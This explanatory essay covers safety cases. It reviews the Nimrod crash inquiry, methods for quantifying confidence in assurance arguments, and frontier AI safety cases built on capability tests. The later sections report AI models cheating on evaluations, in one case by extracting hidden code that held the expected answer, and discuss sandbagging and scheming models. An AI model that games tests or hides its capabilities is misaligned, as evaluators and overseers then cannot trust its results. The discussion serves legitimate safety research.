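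The Ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds that the review called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". This changed the hazard's entry from open to accepted, but nobody had removed the source of heat or shown that fuel could not reach it.

Counter-evidence also emerged in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The review said the rupture should have been a "wake up call". If H73 had included a review trigger, such as any failure of a hot-air duct, the rupture would have been a reason to re-examine the hazard.

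Behind these failures, the review found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is an argument from operating experience, like the one for relaxing restrictions on a robot, and it was weak for similar reasons. Engineers had modified the aircraft during those years, it was getting older, and the RAF had begun to use it much more heavily, including over Afghanistan, so much of the record came from a younger aircraft doing less demanding work.

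### Would the containment procedure have helped?

York issued its guidance in August 2009, nearly three years after the fire. Under its procedure, managers could not have accepted the safety argument while H73 lacked an assessment. They would have had to specify the missing work or move the project into containment, which would have required BAE Systems to report what a fire in that part of the aircraft could do.

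But the procedure would have depended on the same people. Developers can trigger containment only if they admit they have a problem, and the review found that BAE Systems concealed the scale of its problem. Managers can also trigger it, but only if they read the safety case. The Ministry's team already had a safety management plan but, according to Parallel Project Training's copy of the summary, failed to follow it.

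A better form would also have had limited value. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a procedure for the log in which a project tracks its hazards, requires teams either to recommend further action on a hazard or to formally document why they accept it, with an ALARP justification. A rule like this prevents a team from leaving a hazard unclassified indefinitely. It would not by itself have stopped the team from calling H73 tolerable, because requiring a reason does not ensure that the reason is sound.

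A simpler check might have worked at the handover. If the Ministry's representatives had asked what share of the hazards was still open, the truthful answer would have been 40%, which would have given them grounds to refuse the work without knowing anything about hot ducts. Haddon-Cave, citing Tim Kelly of York, warns of a related trap. A GSN diagram may contain the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with an arrow to the hazard log as evidence. A reviewer who sees the arrow may not open the log to check the claim.

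### The defence of safety cases

In his speech, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management", though he compares bad ones to a comfort blanket. He did not conclude that the Ministry should abandon safety cases, and his finding that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss supports keeping them.

This reply seems too convenient, because if supporters blame every failure on poor execution, no accident could ever count against the method. The problems also extended beyond the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave points out that the Ladbroke Grove inquiry had already heard about bureaucratic railway safety cases, written largely to satisfy regulations and often by outside consultants. When different industries keep making the same mistakes, it is reasonable to suspect that the method makes such mistakes easy.

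The stronger defence is to accept this and change the method. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", preparing them in-house instead of outsourcing them, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also endorsed advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe", and to show where further work is needed. The Nimrod's safety case would have been harder to write this way, because an author can cite a long record to claim that an aircraft is safe, but can't as easily claim that the risks are controlled when 40% of the listed hazards are open.

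### Did later practice improve?

Responding to the review, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised and accepted that the Ministry of Defence had failed in its duty. The Nimrods had already stopped refuelling in the air. The review's criticisms also reached other industries. ONR now includes the Nimrod's shortcomings in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors who assess nuclear safety cases.

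The Military Aviation Authority regulates military aviation, and its rules now place more responsibility on the people who operate aircraft. Its *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register and calls for an argument that the aircraft is being operated safely, as well as that it is safe to operate. The Authority's *RI 2022 05* (2022) refers to annual assurance of the "live" safety case by the person responsible for operating the aircraft. These rules address two of Haddon-Cave's complaints, that operators at the Nimrod's home base had no part in its safety case and that safety cases sat on shelves once written.

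The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* gives a less encouraging account, based on the regulator's own audits. It reports that how to develop and use a robust safety case remained poorly defined and therefore poorly understood, especially when the Ministry was buying new aircraft. Too often, a safety case was a store of evidence with no clear argument connecting it. As a result, the armed forces often had to limit how they later used an aircraft to keep the risk under control. Research commissioned by the regulator reported in October 2016, seven years after the review, and the regulator accepted its recommendations.

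Most of this evidence concerns rules, and it does not show whether project teams now have better reasons when they classify a hazard as tolerable. In a thesis on software safety, Osborne argues that past attempts to improve practice seem to have been largely ineffective, possibly because they did not address what prevents engineers from working well. He does not claim that the tools are necessarily deficient. He distinguishes the work engineers do from the work their official processes require, and the Nimrod team's unused safety management plan is a clear example of the difference.

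## Can the remaining doubt be measured?

A manager who has approved forty gaps one at a time still doesn't know how much doubt they leave in total. If she could calculate that the evidence justified 97% confidence that the insulin pump is safe, she could compare this figure with the level her regulator expects, and stop paying for tests once the pump had reached that level. She could also see which gaps lower the figure most and spend money on those first.

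The remaining doubt is hard to measure because most safety arguments are inductive. Rushby (2015) writes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess such arguments. Engineers can use logic to work out what follows if every premise is true, but they can't use logic alone to decide how far to believe the conclusion when they have some doubt about each premise.

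### Three ways to calculate confidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and the arrows show what depends on what. Engineers enter probabilities for the starting nodes. For every other node, they enter a table of how likely it is under each combination of states of the nodes it depends on, and software calculates its overall probability.

The main advantage is that a network can represent a shared weakness. Suppose the pump's dosing software has a serious fault and the engineers run two sets of tests on the same simulator. If the simulator is accurate, which they think is 90% likely, each set has a 1% chance of missing the fault. If it is inaccurate, each has a 50% chance. Overall, each set has a 5.9% chance of missing the fault, so an engineer who treated the two as independent would put the chance that both miss it at 0.35%. A network with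 a node for the simulator gives 2.5%, about seven times as much. (All these figures are invented.)

Belief functions, which come from Dempster–Shafer theory, let an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. In one version, she divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If she has seen the pump's alarm fail in half of a long series of tests, she might assign 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to the claim that it will work next time. If she has never tested it, she might assign 0, 0 and 1. A probability of 50% could describe either situation, so belief functions seem better suited to gaps in knowledge. The analyst then combines her opinions about the evidence into an opinion about each claim. There are several rules for doing this, and the result depends on which one she chooses.

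Adding up the doubts is much simpler. If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false, so engineers can subtract this sum from 1 to get a lower bound on the probability that the conclusion is true.

### Ten premises at 95%

Suppose the pump argument needs all ten of its premises, and the engineers are 95% confident in each. Their confidence that all ten are true depends on how the premises are related.

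| What the engineers know | Confidence that all ten premises are true |
|---|---|
| The premises are independent | 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% |
| Nothing about how the premises are related | At least 1 − (10 × 0.05), or 50% |
| The premises are either all true or all false | 95% |
| Nothing at all about one of the premises | At least 0% |

The 50% figure is the worst case, in which each premise is false in a different 5% of cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give formulas for the product and the sum of doubts, and expect any good estimate to lie between the two. That range may be too pessimistic, because premises that rely on the same team or simulator tend to be true or false together, which can push the chance that all of them are true above 60%. The pump could also be safe if a premise were false, so these figures understate the chance that it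 is safe.

The last row matters most for a claim that nobody knows how to support. If the engineers know nothing about a premise, its probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the argument guarantees nothing about its conclusion even if the other nine premises are certain. Entering 50% for the unknown premise gives about 32% if the premises are independent, but that result depends on a guess. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a strict approach would assign zero confidence to an unsupported claim and to everything that depends on it, although their software lets analysts adjust the figure by hand.

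To guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion, the engineers would need 99.5% confidence in each of the ten premises. Confidence can fall much further in larger arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that rests on four others, each of which rests on four more, and so on for four levels. If the 256 items at the bottom are each 99% certain, multiplying their probabilities gives less than 8%, and adding their doubts guarantees no confidence at all because the total exceeds 100%.

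Taken literally, this would mean a more thorough safety case deserves less confidence, because every extra premise adds doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that small steps are usually easier to justify than large ones. For example, under the DO-178C standard for aircraft software, developers of the least critical software may argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they must add a layer of detailed requirements in between. This adds premises, but engineers can check each link more reliably. Analysts can multiply the result by a factor to account for this, but they must choose the factor themselves, which brings back much of the subjectivity the calculation was meant to reduce.

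### The NASA study

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center investigated whether anyone should rely on such calculations when deciding to put a system into service. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or closely related methods, and one used weighted averages.

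They first looked for evidence that the techniques work. Most of the papers offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. The developers of one technique asked 31 Master's students to judge arguments on a five-point scale. The typical difference between the students' answers and the technique's was between 0.66 and 1.10 points, but the developers had used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. When the developers of another technique surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, 13 agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence and eight were neutral. This is weak support, since nobody can tell from a presentation whether a technique is accurate.

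Graydon and Holloway then tested each technique by reproducing its published example, changing it while keeping the original weights and rules, and looking for an answer that no sensible person would accept. They found one for nine of the twelve techniques. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no worked example that could be reproduced and the example for the third was unsuitable for plausible variations.

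In six techniques, good evidence could hide bad or missing evidence. One example is an argument that covers 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, a technique based on belief functions gives the top claim a score of 0.80 for sufficiency. If the evidence for one hazard instead scores only 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency, the top claim's score falls to 0.77, which the technique still treats as acceptable. A manager who saw only this score would have no reason to ask about the hazard.

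In three techniques, the result depended on how the engineers divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen of the hazards into one, the score for the top claim fell from 0.77 to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

Three more counterexamples were specific to particular techniques:

- A Bayesian network gave 89% confidence in a system's safety when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. With only 0.1% confidence in the list, the network still gave 86%.
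- A questionnaire about a hazard log asks whether there is information on the competence of the people who produced it. Two hopelessly incompetent engineers could score full marks because their incompetence is well documented.
- Another network considers the frequency and the severity of failures separately. It gave identical results for two systems whose risks differed by a factor of 100,000, because it lost track of which failures were both frequent and severe.

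The first of these would be particularly bad for the pump, because its whole argument depends on the hazard list.

Graydon and Holloway consider several replies that supporters might make. The first is that the counterexamples could be unusual cases, and a technique might still be accurate on average. They accept that this is possible but say that showing it would take experiments or historical studies. The second is that engineers have to judge confidence somehow, so an imperfect number is better than none. But a number no more accurate than an opinion may do more harm, because people will trust it more. The third is that calculations are more repeatable. This is useful but not enough, since a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

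An author from each of three of the techniques (Lian Duan, Janusz Górski and Sunil Nair) helped the NASA researchers understand and replicate their work, so the whole study is unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding. It shows that there was no good evidence for relying on these techniques when deciding whether a critical system should enter service. Few of the papers explained how to use the result, so a reader who obtained 80% would not know whether that was enough. The study does not show that probability theory is at fault or that no technique could work.

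### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques failed because they combined judging whether an argument is sound with judging how much confidence it deserves. (They describe all twelve as giving implausible results, but NASA counted nine.) Their own method, Assurance 2.0, separates the two. Assessors first ask whether the argument is sound, then whether its authors have dealt with the defeaters, the stated reasons to doubt it, and finally whether the doubts that remain are tolerable.

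In Assurance 2.0, an argument is sound if its conclusion follows deductively from its premises and there are good enough grounds to accept every premise as true. Logicians use the word slightly differently, because they require the premises to be true. Assurance 2.0 makes a step deductive by adding a side-claim that fills the gap in the reasoning. If the pump's engineers argue for its safety one hazard at a time, the side-claim has to state that the list of hazards is complete and that they have considered the hazards in combination as well as separately.

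Evidence has to pass a threshold, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging it by how much it changes people's confidence. Suppose the engineers were 94% confident in the maximum-dose claim before the tests and 95% confident afterwards. The tests contributed almost nothing to that confidence. If they had raised it from 50% to 95%, they would be much stronger evidence. One measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one. Assessors have to set the threshold themselves, and may apply the idea without calculating anything.

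Some defeaters will remain after investigation. For example, a system may withstand two simultaneous faults, but nobody can rule out a third. Assessors place each remaining doubt in one of three classes, based on how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be.

| Class | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt exceeds the acceptable threshold by itself | The developers have to eliminate or reduce it |
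| Minor | One doubt is acceptable, but many might not be | The developers have to keep the total under control |
| Negligible | All the doubts of this kind are acceptable together | The doubts may remain |

These classes resemble the three that Menon and colleagues use for assurance deficits, but the middle one accounts for how gaps add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor doubts of one kind might be acceptable but a hundred might not. They give the example of software that checks code automatically and leaves difficult cases for a person to review. One mistaken review may hardly matter, but the reviews of a large program could include enough mistakes to cause frequent failures.

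The final stage still depends on expert judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is odd for assessors to calculate their confidence that a system has no dangerous faults while ignoring the residual doubts that might reveal such faults. They justify this by arguing that the ignored risks are insignificant, but they rely on "best-efforts expert review" to establish that. An expert who wrongly classified a doubt as negligible would remove it from the calculation.

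### Does Assurance 2.0 escape the counterexamples?

Bloomfield and Rushby expect their restrictions to remove many of the problems NASA found, because they calculate probabilities only for arguments that have already passed the soundness test. They planned to try NASA's examples once their software was complete, but two of them are easy to check by hand.

The first supports their view. If the pump argument needs the evidence for all 21 hazards and one item deserves only 5% confidence, the product cannot be more than 5%, however good the other evidence is. But the result still depends on how the engineers divide up the hazards. If they give 80% to each of nineteen hazards, the product is about 1.4%. If they merge the nineteen into one hazard and give that 80%, the result is 80%. They should change their estimate when they merge the hazards, but the arithmetic doesn't require it.

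Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the figures to find weak parts of an argument, compare alternatives and decide where extra work would help. They do not ask anyone to trust the absolute values. The uses they recommend are easier to defend because an error that affects every estimate equally may not change which part is weakest.

Even a trustworthy figure would not be the chance of an accident, because a pump with a dangerous fault might run for years without the fault ever mattering. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects the two. If *c* is the confidence that the system has no dangerous fault and *f* is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use, the chance of surviving *n* uses is:

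*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose *c* is 90%, and a faulty pump has a one in a thousand chance of failing dangerously each day. The chance of getting through 1,000 days safely is then about 94%, and the chance of safe operation stays above 90% however long the patient uses the pump. Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain why aircraft certification has succeeded even though a fleet will make far more flights than anyone could test beforehand. Each period of safe flying then supports a prediction for a somewhat longer one.

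But the explanation needs an initial confidence of about 90% or more, which they concede may be hard to reach with their calculations. They expect people to decide whether the case is good enough by considering everything together. The most important number would therefore come from human judgement, with the calculations as one of several aids.

### A seven-day deadline for an AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its example comes from an inability argument, which claims that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. The harm here is cyber misuse, which means using the system to carry out cyberattacks. Testers cannot check for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument also relies on monitoring. If a new kind of attack appears, the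 developer will take the system offline within seven days.

The researchers divide this into three claims. The developer will detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five days, and shut the system down within one more day. Each claim has a side-claim about its evidence, and one more side-claim is that there will be no delays between the three activities. All seven need a probability.

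With invented probabilities of between 60% and 90% for the seven items, the product is about 17% and the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of zero. To reach 95%, the researchers would need about 99.3% confidence in every item, which they consider very hard to achieve. They add that the fragment is a small part of a much larger case and that even 95% might be too low for a serious harm. They say that both calculations assume the items are independent, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower bound however the items are related. The developer could therefore justify a higher figure by showing that the items tend to be true or false together.

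An argument with two independent ways to establish the same claim could do better. If each had an 80% chance of working, the chance that both would fail would be only 4%. The researchers suggest exploring such structures. They also suggest including the probability in the claim itself, for example by arguing that the chance of losses above a certain amount is no more than a stated percentage. Engineers could then build the argument around the specific risk instead of applying a general formula to it afterwards.

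### Asking a panel of language models

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The researchers had no human experts available, so they used fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds to converge. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers changed less between rounds.

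To test the panel, the researchers gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the website's forecasters. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. This result is encouraging but limited, because good calibration doesn't require any ability to tell which events will happen. Someone who answers "30%" to every question is perfectly calibrated if 30% of the events happen.

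The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in a published template for the cyber argument was correct. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worries that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown (67%). It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Given the age of the training data, that figure can hardly reflect later research on scheming.

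When the researchers ran the process ten times, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points. This consistency helps an outside reviewer reproduce a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is right. Fifty copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, whatever roles they play. The 69% also can't be checked against an outcome, as answers to the forecasting questions can. For now, the researchers expect developers to use human experts, either alone or with help from language models.

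### Which doubt should developers investigate first?

Rough probabilities might still help a developer decide where to start. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends beginning with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the safety case. Developers then rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the defeater is correct + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort needed to investigate it

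Each of the three quantities runs from 0 to 1 and can have its own weight. The researchers compare two defeaters in the seven-day argument, again with invented figures and equal weights. One is that new kinds of attack have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, and the other is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure.

| | Undetected attacks | Pressure on managers |
|---|---|---|
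| Probability that the defeater is correct | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gain in confidence if it is refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The developer should therefore investigate undetected attacks first. That seems reasonable, but the formula is flawed because it adds the first two quantities. A defeater that is 90% likely to be correct but has no effect on confidence would score 1.5 for the same effort as the undetected attacks, and would come first. The researchers notice that probability outweighs the gain in their example, and advise developers to test how different weights change the ranking. Multiplying the two quantities would prevent a harmless defeater from coming first, but would still combine the chance that a doubt is correct with the benefit of finding that it is wrong. Developers would do better to score the harm to the argument if the doubt is correct.

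The researchers agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are more useful for comparisons than as absolute measures. Many practitioners are more sceptical. The paper cites interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. The researchers think developers and regulators may more realistically aim for a detailed, shared understanding of the risks than for a reliable percentage.

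They also find a problem that better estimates would not solve. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict new kinds of attack. If there is doubt about whether the monitoring would detect such an attack in time, Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to judge how likely that failure is and how much harm it would cause, and for that they would need to know something about the attack. The researchers suggest arguing instead that the system and its surroundings could withstand an unforeseen attack, but they leave that argument for others to develop.

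## What do AI safety cases based on capability tests leave unsupported?

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) judged in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a complete safety case was not yet feasible for a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. Researchers have instead drafted safety case sketches, which are incomplete but show what a full safety case would have to establish. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems as fundamentally different from the deterministic, specified systems for which engineers designed safety cases. Engineers of an insulin pump decide what its software should do and then check that it does so, whereas developers of frontier AI train a model first and then test it to find out what it can do.

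Safety case sketches based on capability tests mostly use an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to rely on this argument because developers already test for dangerous capabilities. The argument is appealing because it is simple. If a model cannot help with a cyberattack, it doesn't matter whether users can talk it out of refusing. However, the evidence consists of failed tests, and a model can fail a test for reasons other than inability.

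### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their template for cyberattacks starts from the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and reaches a test score in five steps:

1. Divide attacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones, which do not. The developer tests for conventional attacks and monitors for novel ones, with a plan to take the system offline if necessary.
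2. List the risk models for conventional attacks. Each names an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
3. Choose proxy tasks, which are tasks that testers can run safely in place of a real attack. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The pass mark reflects what an apprentice would score.
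4. Choose how to run the tests, for example with the system working alone or with volunteers using it.
5. Show that the system scored below the pass mark and that the testers brought out its full capability.

The table lists the main premises behind these steps.

| Premise | How Goemans and colleagues mark it |
|---|---|
| Every attack is either conventional or novel | "logically true", so they leave it as "an assumption unsupported by evidence" |
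| The developer would notice a novel attack and respond in time | Supported by plans for monitoring and shutdown, with two defeaters left unanswered |
| The list of risk models is adequate | Supported by expert review, but "Have we identified all relevant risk models?" is an open question |
| The tasks and the pass mark reflect real attacks | Supported by experiments and expert estimates, but the experiments have "limitations in ecological validity" (they may not match real conditions) |
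| Only the tasks and the pass mark could make a proxy inadequate | "an assumption unsupported by evidence" |
| There are enough ways of running the tests | Supported by expert input, but "How many evaluation setups are enough?" is an open question |
| The testers tried hard enough to bring out the system's capability | Supported by records, reviews and further training, but their view of other people's techniques "is always imperfect" |
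| The system did not underperform on purpose | A "hypothetical" problem, with further training as evidence against it |
| Nothing else could have lowered the score | "an assumption unsupported by evidence" |

Goemans and colleagues use the same phrase for three very different claims. The division into conventional and novel attacks is a tautology and needs no evidence, like the pump's division into commanded and uncommanded infusions. The other two are claims about the world, and the last premise is false if anything else could have lowered the score. OMG's data format would let an author declare the tautology "axiomatic" and the other two "assumed", so a reviewer would know which claims to check.

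### Is the list of risk models complete?

The list of risk models serves the same purpose as the hazard list in the pump argument. If the risk models leave out a way of causing serious harm, the developer learns nothing about that harm from good test results.

Goemans and colleagues keep the list short by focusing on the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if a system cannot help with a basic attack, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for AI. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, despite doing better on average. This comparison of successive models doesn't test the assumption directly, but it suggests that capabilities do not all improve together. A model might fail a beginner's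 exercise and still help an expert with one difficult part of an attack.

The list can also have gaps because governments keep some methods of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. That could improve the list, but an outside reviewer might not be allowed to see the changes.

Every attack is either conventional or novel, but a safety case that divides attacks this way can still lack evidence about some of them. If the developer forgets a familiar kind of attack, it goes untested because it is not on the list, and nobody wrote the monitoring plan with it in mind because it is not novel.

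In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues examine the same premise in a sketch about models that covertly pursue their own goals. They recommend consulting diverse experts and updating the list regularly, but say that "there is no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness of threat modeling".

The template's risk models have two known omissions. They cover attackers who become more skilled, but not those who attack more often without becoming more skilled. They also cover only AI that assists people. Goemans and colleagues mention AI systems that might threaten others by acting autonomously, but call such capabilities "speculative" and leave them for later research.

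Autonomous attacks are less speculative now. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes AISI's tests of a model from the AI company Anthropic. With minimal human input, the model became the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company. The test was controlled, so it does not show that the model would attack anybody unprompted. But a developer can no longer leave autonomous attacks out of a safety case on the grounds that no model could carry one out.

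### Do the proxy tasks stand for real attacks?

A proxy task supports an inability argument only if failing it shows that the system could not help with the real attack. Capture-the-flag challenges are convenient because a computer can mark them, but they differ from real attacks. The solver usually knows that the author has planted a weakness, and no security team is trying to stop the attack.

Those differences make the challenge easier than a real attack, which weakens the argument only a little, because a system that fails the easier task will probably fail the harder one. A challenge that is harder than the real attack weakens the argument more. A puzzle may require an obscure trick that no criminal would need. A criminal may also avoid the technical problem by sending an email that persuades an employee to reveal a password, and a model that failed the puzzle could still write that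 email.

The pass mark also has gaps. To set it, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without the AI system, but study volunteers don't have a criminal's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues also list as a defeater that testers may favor tasks the system performs badly on because their company wants to release the system. They suggest outside validation of the tasks, which would help counter that incentive but wouldn't make the volunteers more representative of criminals.

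A proxy used in biology has better support. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and it tested this capability in a real laboratory. A laboratory test is much better evidence for a proxy than an expert's opinion, but this one concerns biology, and its result counted against the claim that AI is incapable.

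Cybersecurity tests are becoming too easy. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours. The models did this even though AISI had limited how much text they could process. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI said that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate how long a task the models could handle.

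An inability argument depends on models failing tests, so a suite that the newest models almost always pass cannot support one. Passing these tests does not prove that a model could attack a real company, and AISI warns against reading a single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. Testers can replace the short challenges with simulations of whole networks, which are closer to real attacks, but Mythos Preview has already completed one.

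### Did the testers bring out the full capability?

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out an AI system's full capability. Goemans and colleagues say that the most thorough elicitation typically includes trying many prompts, giving the system tools such as a web browser, and training it further on relevant data. Testers should continue until further effort brings little improvement. The list omits how much work the system may do on each attempt, which has since turned out to matter a lot.

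AI models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt to control costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that, in a study with the AI security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until recently, extra tokens had rarely changed the results, because models got stuck early. That began to change with models released around November 2025.

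AISI later estimated how the token budget affects time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes four times out of five. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, and a model that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that lacks the ability.

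If a model's test score is still rising when its token budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. An inability argument requires an upper bound, meaning a level of capability that the model cannot exceed.

Developers can partly close this gap by testing at several budgets and checking whether the score levels off. On HealthBench, a set of health-care tasks, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget, but on the cyber tasks the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

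An attempt at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many attackers could afford that, so under ACARP a developer would struggle to justify a much lower limit by the cost of a single attempt. But a full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and repeated attempts, and AISI found that each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. To illustrate the risk of stopping early, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On those figures, each doubling adds about five percentage points, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The developer has to stop somewhere, so a reviewer needs to know what limit it used.

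### Three estimates for one model

Giving a model more tokens doesn't make a capability test reliable if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

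METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three ways of scoring these attempts is satisfactory. A model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may make the figure too low. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks and produced an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures robust.

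METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is still an inability argument, but it now requires METR to trust scores from the company whose model it is assessing. METR also has to assume that the model did not depart far from the trend, which is one of the things testing is meant to check. AISI has found such departures in cyber tasks, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above its earlier trend. METR's conclusion may be right, and because METR published all three figures, readers can see how little the main test contributed to it.

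Cheating also creates a problem for the last premise in the template, that nothing else could have lowered the score. Goemans and colleagues allow for two causes of a misleadingly low score: testers who did not try hard enough, and a model that underperformed on purpose. Cheating that lowers a score fits neither, because the model is trying to raise its score and the testers may have worked as hard as anyone could. A developer could make the premise true by definition by counting every accidental cause as a lack of effort, but would then have to rule out an open-ended list of causes to show that the testers had done enough.

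### Could the model underperform on purpose?

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that current models were "very unlikely" to be capable of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. This second judgment seems doubtful, because a model that hides a capability from testers might still use it to help a criminal. Sandbagging also doesn't require the model to have a plan of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers might cause it by accident through poor training, and that a bad actor could train a model to do it.

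Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, but that argument is circular if the test measures the capabilities that sandbagging requires. The developer can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, which works only as long as the model reasons in text that people can understand. Or the developer can try to prevent sandbagging, which Balesni and colleagues call "an open research problem".

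The main proposal for preventing a model from feigning inability is to train it on correct examples of tasks very similar to those in the test. Once it has learned to solve the examples, it should have difficulty feigning inability on the test itself. This assumes that the model cannot resist the training and that the examples come from a source at least as capable as the model. The examples must also suit the way the model works. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If all the examples use algebra, training may push the model towards that weaker method and make it look less capable than it is.

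Taylor and colleagues tested whether people could detect sandbagging. One team trained some of a set of models to underperform in certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. But when the second team trained the models on a single correct example of the test task, every underperforming model recovered its full performance.

The training also improved some of the honest models, so improvement was not a reliable sign that a model had been hiding its ability. For an inability argument, however, the developer needs to know how well the model can perform after training, not whether it was hiding anything before. The experiment therefore supports this premise more than the testers' failure suggests.

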